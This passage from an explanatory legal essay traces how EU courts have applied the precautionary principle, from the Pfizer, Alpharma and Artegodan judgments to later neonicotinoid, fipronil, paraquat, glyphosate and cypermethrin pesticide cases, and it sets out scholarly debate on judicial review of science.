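Finally, the court reviewed whether the Council had made a manifest error of assessment on the information available in December 1998. The judges refused to choose between the rival scientific views and found no such error.

### Costs and benefits

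The General Court applied the same deferential proportionality test as in the BSE rulings. It described a cost-benefit analysis as a particular expression of proportionality in risk management, so economic losses were legally relevant. But it ranked health above economic interests and accepted that protecting health can justify even substantial losses for some businesses.

The benefits of virginiamycin were also modest. Farmers did not strictly need growth promoters and could raise animals by other methods, although this might cost them and their customers more. The judges weighed higher production costs against the risk of permanently losing a human medicine, and concluded that the ban was not disproportionate. The case does not show how they would have decided if the banned product had itself protected people's health.

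### Alpharma and the missing opinion

Alpharma appeared to have a stronger procedural argument than Pfizer, because the institutions had never asked SCAN for an opinion on bacitracin zinc. The EU's Scientific Steering Committee had set up a working group on antibiotic resistance, but the Council banned bacitracin zinc about six months before the group's report was due in mid-1999.

The General Court said that an authority must normally consult the competent scientific committee, even where the legislation does not require it, unless it can ensure that it is acting on an equivalent scientific basis. The court found that the institutions had such a basis in SCAN's opinions on the other banned antibiotics and in reports by international, EU and national bodies. The institutions could therefore adopt what the press release calls a "horizontal approach" and exclude from feed any antibiotic in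 the class that doctors also used. The court rejected Alpharma's argument that it should have had a hearing, because companies have no such right when the Council adopts legislation of general application.

The approach makes sense for antibiotics because the concern was a mechanism that several of them shared, but Segnana sees some leniency in it. The two judgments also give institutions an awkward incentive not to seek a scientific opinion, since they must answer an unfavourable one with reasons of comparable scientific quality. The duty to consult is meant to prevent this, but *Alpharma* shows that a court may excuse a failure to consult.

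### Artegodan and the limits of changing one's mind

Eleven weeks later the General Court described precaution in stronger terms but ruled against the Commission. *Artegodan GmbH and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2002) concerned amphetamine-like appetite suppressants, such as amfepramone and phentermine, that doctors had long prescribed for obesity. In 1996 the EU's committee on medicines reviewed them because a study had linked appetite suppressants to primary pulmonary hypertension, a lung disease that is usually fatal. The committee found that patients lost two to five kilograms on average in the short term and regained weight as soon as they stopped taking the drugs. It still concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, provided that the companies changed the product information. In August 1999 the committee reached the opposite conclusion, and in March 2000 the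 Commission ordered the member states to withdraw the drugs.

The Commission lost because it had no power to order the withdrawals. National authorities had approved the drugs under national procedures. The Commission argued that the 1996 review had brought them under EU control, but the judges held that the provision behind the review allowed only for consultation and left the decision to the member states. This finding was enough to annul the withdrawals, and the Court of Justice (2003) confirmed on appeal that the Commission had no legal basis for ordering them.

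The judges then explained why the withdrawals would have been unlawful even if the Commission had had the power to make them. This part of the judgment did not affect the outcome, but it contains the passage for which *Artegodan* is best known. There, the General Court called precaution "a general principle of Community law" that requires authorities to take appropriate measures against specific potential risks to public health, safety and the environment, and to put those interests above economic ones. It derived the principle from several treaty articles that call for a high level of protection.

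The word "requires" goes further than the BSE rulings and *Pfizer*, which had established only that the institutions may act. Under *Artegodan*, the authority must suspend or withdraw a medicine if new data raise serious doubts about its safety or efficacy and those doubts make the balance of benefits and risks unfavourable. Outside such specific rules, the duty leaves the authority considerable room, because the judges let it choose its level of protection.

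The judges then explained that a company seeking approval must prove that its drug is effective and safe. While the approval is valid, normally for five years at a time, the burden of proof is on the authority. It needs "solid and convincing evidence" that may reasonably raise doubts, but it does not have to resolve the scientific uncertainty.

The Commission did not have such evidence. Its own expert confirmed that the committee had used the same data in 1999 as in 1996, and that the only two new studies were too poor to add anything. The committee had changed its criterion and now expected an obesity drug to produce lasting weight loss. The Commission cited medical guidelines as proof of a new consensus. The General Court held that a new consensus can justify withdrawal only if new data or information support it, or if the authority admits in detail that its earlier assessment was wrong.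 It also found that the guidelines did not contain a new criterion, since the committee had already named lasting weight loss as the aim of treatment in 1996.

This looks stricter than *Pfizer*, where the Council could ban a product against its own committee's advice. The difference is partly because Denmark had produced new evidence about virginiamycin, and partly because withdrawing a medicine can itself harm patients, whereas nobody's treatment depended on virginiamycin in feed. The judges said that, without solid evidence against a drug, the need to keep a range of treatments available favours leaving it on the market.

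### Should judges review science?

*Pfizer* started a long academic debate about whether courts can check scientific decisions without making them. *The Precautionary Principle and the Uncertainty Paradox* (van Asselt and Vos, 2006) analyses the case. Their "uncertainty paradox" is that people acknowledge that science cannot settle a question but still look to scientists for certainty. In a related article, *The Precautionary Principle in Times of Intermingled Uncertainty and Risk*, van Asselt and Vos find contradictions in precautionary thinking in *Pfizer* and call for information about uncertainty to become part of the regulatory process.

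The paradox fits some of the case well. SCAN would not make a full assessment without quantitative evidence, although the lack of such evidence was the reason for considering precaution. Pfizer likewise wanted definitive studies. The General Court rejected that demand but did not avoid the problem entirely. It defined risk as a function of probability and said that an assessment should establish how probable harm is, which scientists often cannot do in these cases. The Court's rule on departing from expert advice is also a problem, because an institution that disagrees with a committee only about how much risk to accept must still give scientific reasons, and may end up presenting a political choice as a scientific one.

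Another criticism is that judges have begun to act as experts themselves. Knuth and Vos (2024), in *When EU Courts meet science*, describe a shift from deference to closer review since *Pfizer*. They think procedural review can work without judges examining the science itself, but find that the line between procedure and substance is sometimes unclear, and warn that courts risk becoming "super-experts". Weimer and Morvillo go further in *Out of balance*, arguing that the General Court overstepped its role in *CWS Powder*, a later case on chemicals, and should return to a more deferential approach. The concern is greater because the EU recruits its judges as legal generalists, as *On crosswords and jigsaw puzzles* points out.

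These warnings are more about how courts later used *Pfizer* than about the judgment itself. In 2002 the General Court mostly checked who had given advice, whether they had explained it and whether the Council had answered it. The clearest exception is its finding that the institutions knew enough to evaluate the rat study without SCAN, which it could hardly make without some view of how much expertise the study required. But that finding favoured the Council, so the judges did not replace its decision with their own. Some critics worry instead that the courts check too little. The Regulatory Review's *European Court of Justice Fails to Scrutinize Precautionary Principle* (2011) criticises the Court of Justice for endorsing the *Pfizer* conditions in *Gowan*, a later pesticide case, without checking whether the Commission had met them.

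Segnana defends the judgment on democratic grounds. He argues that when it is uncertain whether a risk is real, political bodies must decide whether society should accept it, because they, unlike scientists, are accountable for the choice. He quotes the General Court's statement that "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority". He also approves of the procedural conditions, which ensure that a decision rests on scientific data that a court can verify.

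His argument is persuasive on the central dispute in *Pfizer*. SCAN made a scientific finding when it said that the extent of transfer was unknown. But its view that the data did not justify a ban also depended on how much risk Europeans should accept, a question on which it had no special authority. His argument is weaker where an institution and its advisers disagree about what a study found, as they did over the rats. Political accountability does not help a minister interpret an experiment, so the duty to give scientific reasons is then the main protection for a company facing a ban.

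## Pesticide approvals and bans in court

Pfizer sued because it thought the Council had been too cautious. Pesticide companies have brought similar cases, but governments and environmental groups have also gone to court because they thought the Commission was not cautious enough.

Most of these disputes concern Regulation 1107/2009, which has been in force since June 2011 and expressly rests on the precautionary principle. The EU approves active substances, the ingredients that act against pests, weeds or plant diseases. As Paulini (2020) explains in *Fact or Fiction*, a company applies to one member state, which drafts an assessment. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) then gives its conclusions, and the Commission proposes a decision on which a committee of national officials votes. Member states separately authorise the finished products, which combine active substances with other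 ingredients. At both stages, the applicant must show that there are no harmful effects on health and no unacceptable effects on the environment. For an active substance, the applicant only has to show this for one representative use of one product.

### Neonicotinoids and bees

Clothianidin, imidacloprid and thiamethoxam are neonicotinoids, insecticides that farmers often apply to seeds before sowing. The Court of Justice sets out the evidence against them in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021). After misuse of such products destroyed honeybee colonies, the Commission asked EFSA in March 2011 to review the existing method of assessing risks to bees. A year later, two studies in *Science* concluded that ordinary levels of thiamethoxam and imidacloprid could considerably affect the survival of honeybee and bumblebee colonies. A third study covered clothianidin. EFSA first responded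 in June 2012 that scientists needed to test other exposure levels and situations.

EFSA published its full assessment in January 2013. It found high acute risks, varying by substance and crop, from the dust that drifts when farmers sow treated seed, from residues in nectar and pollen, and, for thiamethoxam in maize, from droplets that the plants exude. EFSA also listed many data gaps, including on the long-term survival of colonies and on other pollinators. In May 2013 the Commission banned most uses of the substances on about 100 crops, among them oilseed rape, sunflowers and maize, as well as all non-professional use and the sale of treated seeds for many crops.

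Bayer and Syngenta sued for annulment, and Syngenta also claimed at least €367.9 million in compensation. The General Court dismissed both actions on 17 May 2018. Only Bayer appealed, and it lost in 2021.

The courts upheld the restrictions largely because the legislation had changed. According to the General Court's press release, *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018), the 2009 regulation substantially strengthened the protection of bees. A substance can now be approved only if bees' exposure is negligible or if its use has no unacceptable effects on the survival and development of colonies. Bayer objected that the Commission had shown a risk to individual bees, not to colonies. The parties agreed that the two risks were correlated, but nobody knew how many bees a colony could lose before it was in danger. The courts held that the Commission did not have to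 wait for that figure.

The Court of Justice also held that, to restrict an approved substance, the Commission needs "solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubt about whether the substance still meets the approval criteria, the same standard as in *Artegodan*. The burden of proof then returns to the company, which must show that the substance does meet them. The Court refused to require stronger proof for restricting an approved substance than for rejecting a new one.

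Bayer also complained that the assessment was rushed. EFSA was preparing new guidance on testing, and the General Court accepted that waiting for it might have ruled out some suspected risks. The Court of Justice replied that nobody can demand an exhaustive risk assessment where the precautionary principle applies, because the principle presupposes uncertainty. It added that the Commission did not have to give Bayer time to carry out new studies. The deadline therefore matters, because an authority that allows little time for an assessment will have more uncertainty to rely on. The judges checked the deadline, and EFSA had about eight months, while the regulation provides for three.

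The Commission's case was weakest on uses that EFSA had not assessed. The Commission had asked EFSA only about treated seeds and granules, but it also restricted spraying on leaves. The judges allowed that restriction where the Commission could reasonably assume that spraying posed similar risks. They found that the studies on whether the substances travel down through a plant were too weak to support that assumption, but they accepted that spray could fall on the soil and enter the plant through its roots.

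Neither side had shown how often amateur gardeners misused the products. Bayer said a survey showed that some 80 per cent of people read pesticide labels always or most of the time, but the survey's figure was 66 per cent. The General Court relied on the other 34 per cent and on the toxicity of the substances. It even upheld the ban on indoor use, because some people might take the products outside. That comes close to the conjecture ruled out in *Pfizer*. The Court of Justice accepted this reasoning because, when setting the acceptable level of risk, the institutions may consider how easily the instructions for use can be enforced.

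By then the Commission had tightened the restrictions. Agence Europe's *General Court stresses principle of precaution to justify restrictions* reports that national experts agreed in April 2018 to extend the ban to all field crops, allowing use only in permanent greenhouses. Bayer did not challenge the stricter rules, so its appeal mattered mainly for a possible claim for damages.

### Fipronil and the missing impact assessment

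On the day it ruled against Bayer, the General Court annulled most of the restrictions on fipronil, an insecticide made by BASF. EFSA had found that dust in maize fields posed a high acute risk to bees, but it could not complete its assessment of dust for other field crops, including sunflowers. In August 2013 the Commission limited fipronil to greenhouse crops and to the seeds of a few vegetables harvested before they flower.

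BASF won because the Commission had not first compared the consequences of acting with those of not acting, a comparison that the Communication requires. The General Court held that this omission breached the precautionary principle, and it annulled the precautionary measure even though nobody had shown that fipronil was safe for bees.

The comparison can be simple. For the neonicotinoids, an internal note to the responsible commissioner was enough. An annex to the note summarised a study supplied by the companies on how a ban would affect the economy, employment and the environment. It also mentioned that environmental groups wanted a total ban and that the Commission had no complete overview of alternative products. Bayer complained that the summary of the study consisted of four bullet points. The General Court answered that the Communication does not require a formal report or precise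 calculations, which are usually impossible when the consequences are uncertain.

The Court of Justice later cast doubt on whether the Commission must compare advantages and disadvantages at all. In its 2021 judgment, it observed that the pesticide rules require only a risk assessment, and it treated the comparison as optional. It then rejected Bayer's argument "even assuming" that a separate duty exists. *BASF Agro* is therefore a less secure precedent than it appeared in 2018. The Commission would still be unwise to skip the comparison, because its measures must be proportionate, and it can hardly defend them as such without having considered their effects.

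BASF's victory changed little in practice. The ban on treated seeds remained because BASF did not sell them and so could not challenge it. Agri-Pulse's *European court backs neonicotinoid restrictions* reports that growers would notice no difference, because BASF had decided not to renew fipronil's registration as a seed treatment.

### Paraquat and the duty to refuse approval

The principle permitted the Commission to restrict a substance in these cases, but in *Sweden v Commission* (2007), decided under the directive that preceded the 2009 regulation, it helped to establish that the Commission should have refused to approve one. The Commission had approved paraquat, a weedkiller that can kill birds and hares and whose long-term effects on the people who spray it were uncertain. The Commission argued that users would be safe if they followed the recommended practices, and that protective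 measures would keep the risk to animals acceptable.

The directive prohibited authorisation if operators' exposure exceeded an official limit, the Acceptable Operator Exposure Level. Sweden relied on two studies, one from Guatemala and one from France, in which exposure exceeded that limit. The General Court held that such solid evidence, raising reasonable doubts about safety, in principle justifies refusing approval. Before approving a substance with restrictions, the Commission must establish "beyond a reasonable doubt" that those restrictions will make its use comply with the law. The Commission had not done so for people or animals, and the court annulled the approval.

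The directive set the conditions for approval, and the precautionary principle required refusal if the evidence left doubt about whether they were met. In *Bayer*, the General Court likewise said that the principle "requires" the Commission to withdraw or amend an approval when new data invalidate the earlier finding that a substance meets the criteria. Without such criteria, a claimant would have the much harder task of persuading judges that the chosen level of protection was too low.

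### Blaise and the validity of the regulation

The most general challenge came from a criminal trial. Activists had damaged containers of glyphosate weedkiller in Ariège, France, and argued in their defence that they were protecting public health. The criminal court in Foix asked the Court of Justice whether Regulation 1107/2009 itself was precautionary enough to be valid.

In *Blaise* (2019) the Court answered that the legislature must give authorities a framework that provides enough information to assess the risks to health. It then looked for manifest errors in the regulation and found none:

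| Doubt about the regulation | The Court's answer |
|---|---|
| The applicant identifies the active substance in its product | The regulation defines active substances by their action on pests or plants |
| The EU assesses active substances, but farmers use mixtures | Authorities must consider combined effects at both the EU and the national stage |
| Companies supply the safety studies | The studies must meet set standards, and authorities must ask for more data if they are insufficient |
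| The rules do not require the same long-term toxicity tests for finished products as for active substances | A member state may authorise a product only after excluding immediate and delayed harm |

Here the Court used the principle as a standard for reviewing legislation, and it upheld the regulation. Paulini objects that the Court tested only whether the regulation was adequate in general, not whether each rule gave authorities the information they needed, and that it ignored problems in how authorities applied the rules. The criticism is fair, especially on long-term toxicity, where the Court relied on a general duty to exclude harm although the rules did not require the tests that would reveal it. But by upholding the regulation on this basis, the Court also committed itself to reading it strictly, and environmental groups later used that reading against the Commission.

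### Emergency permits, renewals and extensions

The regulation allows a member state to authorise a product for up to 120 days if a danger to crops cannot be contained by any other reasonable means. Belgium used this power to permit seed treatments with banned neonicotinoids. The environmental network Pesticide Action Network Europe (PAN Europe) and others challenged this, and in C-162/21 (2023) the Court of Justice held that a member state may not permit treated seeds that an EU regulation has expressly prohibited. The Court used the precautionary principle to support a narrow reading of the exception.

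The precautionary principle had a similar function in 2024, when the Court ruled on Dutch authorisations of the pesticides Pitcher and Dagonis. Cuatrecasas' *CJEU ruling* explains that a national authority must consider whether an active substance in a product disrupts human hormones, using the reliable scientific knowledge available when it examines the application. The authority therefore cannot rely only on the EU's earlier approval of the substance. GMWatch's *Member states do not properly carry out pesticide assessments* quotes the Court's reminder that the regulation's provisions "are based on the precautionary principle".

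The principle did more work in *PAN Europe v Commission* (C-316/24 P), decided on 18 December 2025. It concerned cypermethrin, an insecticide whose approval the Commission renewed in 2021 although EFSA had identified four critical areas of concern. PAN Europe used a procedure called internal review, which allows environmental organisations to ask an EU institution to reconsider its own act. The Commission refused, and the General Court upheld the refusal in 2024. On appeal, according to a summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Court largely reversed that result and annulled the refusal in four respects:

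- The Commission had not shown that the batches used in safety studies were representative of the pesticide. The General Court had accepted the view of the member state assessing the substance over EFSA's without explaining why.
- EFSA had found a high risk to insects and other arthropods that the pesticide was not meant to kill. The Commission relied on protective measures outside the treated fields without showing that they were realistic, and left that question to the member states.
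- Cypermethrin is a mixture of eight isomers, molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. The Commission allowed the companies to supply data on them later, although the data should have been in the application.
- Nobody had shown that the representative product had undergone an assessment of long-term toxicity.

On the last point, neither EFSA nor the member state had examined the question, and the Commission had inferred from this that there was no problem. The Court held that the precautionary principle forbids presuming that a pesticide product is harmless. Specific tests must rule out long-term toxicity, and assessing each ingredient separately is not enough because ingredients can interact. The ruling made breach of the general duty recognised in *Blaise* a ground for annulment.

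The judgment annulled the Commission's refusal to reconsider the re-approval of cypermethrin, but did not itself withdraw the substance from the market. PAN Europe describes the judgment as a ruling that the re-approval was unlawful, and the Court's reasoning supports that description. The Commission must now reconsider the request in line with the judgment.

A month earlier, the General Court had limited the Commission's practice of extending approvals when a renewal procedure runs late. Agence Europe's *EU General Court rules against automatic extension of approvals* reports on three cases in which the court described extensions as provisional and exceptional. One concerned dimoxystrobin, a fungicide whose approval the Commission had extended seven times. In a letter to the Commission, *Key lessons from recent EU Court rulings on Pesticide Regulation* (2026), PAN Europe explains that the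 Commission must examine each case and grant only the time needed to finish the evaluation. The General Court added that the Commission must respect the precautionary principle and put health and the environment before agricultural production when it extends an approval. The Commission had already refused to renew dimoxystrobin's approval, but the court still ruled on the case to prevent similar conduct in future.

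### Leonelli's critique

The legal scholar Leonelli argued, before most of these rulings, that courts can do little with the precautionary principle when someone uses it to challenge a measure as too lax. On this account, judges intervene only when both the uncertainty and the possible harm are very large, as with paraquat. When France challenged the relaxation of controls on brain diseases in sheep and goats, the General Court repeatedly described the risk as low or very low and ruled for the Commission. Judges can compare levels of risk in this way, but they avoid the principle's central question of whether an uncertain risk is worth taking at all.

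Leonelli also argues that failures in applying the rules are not a matter for judicial review and that politicians have to correct them. The regulation in *Blaise* was sound as written, but the European Parliament had found that national authorities lacked staff and money and relied too heavily on EU assessments of active substances when they authorised products. In Leonelli's view, the judges had no legal basis for a different answer.

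The later judgments show that the conclusion is too broad. It holds for challenges to legislation, because poor application does not make a regulation invalid. But someone who challenges an individual decision can ask a court to examine how an authority applied the rules, as PAN Europe did over cypermethrin and dimoxystrobin. In the cypermethrin case, missing evidence was enough even without a finding that the overall risk was very high, because the law required someone to establish that a use was safe.

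Leonelli is more convincing about what judges leave undecided. In these rulings, the courts enforced criteria that the legislature had already chosen. They did not decide how much risk to insects or people Europeans should accept, and their judgments do not give national authorities more staff or create missing rules on data. In a 2025 case on the other ingredients in pesticides, for instance, the General Court held that member states must reject applications that lack the necessary data. But it dismissed PAN Europe's action, and the EU still has no common list of the data companies must provide on those ingredients.

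PAN Europe's *EU Court rulings should lead to better regulation of pesticides* claims that the judgments on cypermethrin, dimoxystrobin and other ingredients had not yet changed anything in practice. PAN Europe was a party to all three cases and is not a neutral observer, but it gives specific examples. Its letter of May 2026 lists new proposals to extend approvals, including for substances that EFSA considers hormone-disrupting. It also says that Belgium granted an emergency permit in 2026 for uses of cypermethrin that the EU had banned in 2021. That permit is less clearly unlawful than the letter suggests, because C-162/21 concerned an express ban on treated seeds and PAN Europe applies it to other restrictions.

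The political process that Leonelli prefers may not produce more caution either. foodwatch's *Legal Opinion Food and Feed Safety Omnibus* (2026), written for several German campaign groups, argues that a Commission plan to remove the time limits on approvals of active substances would abolish periodic review, and that the Commission's other powers to re-examine substances would not make up for the loss. If the legislature adopted the plan, approvals without an expiry date would need no extension, so the 2025 rulings on extensions would no longer apply to them.
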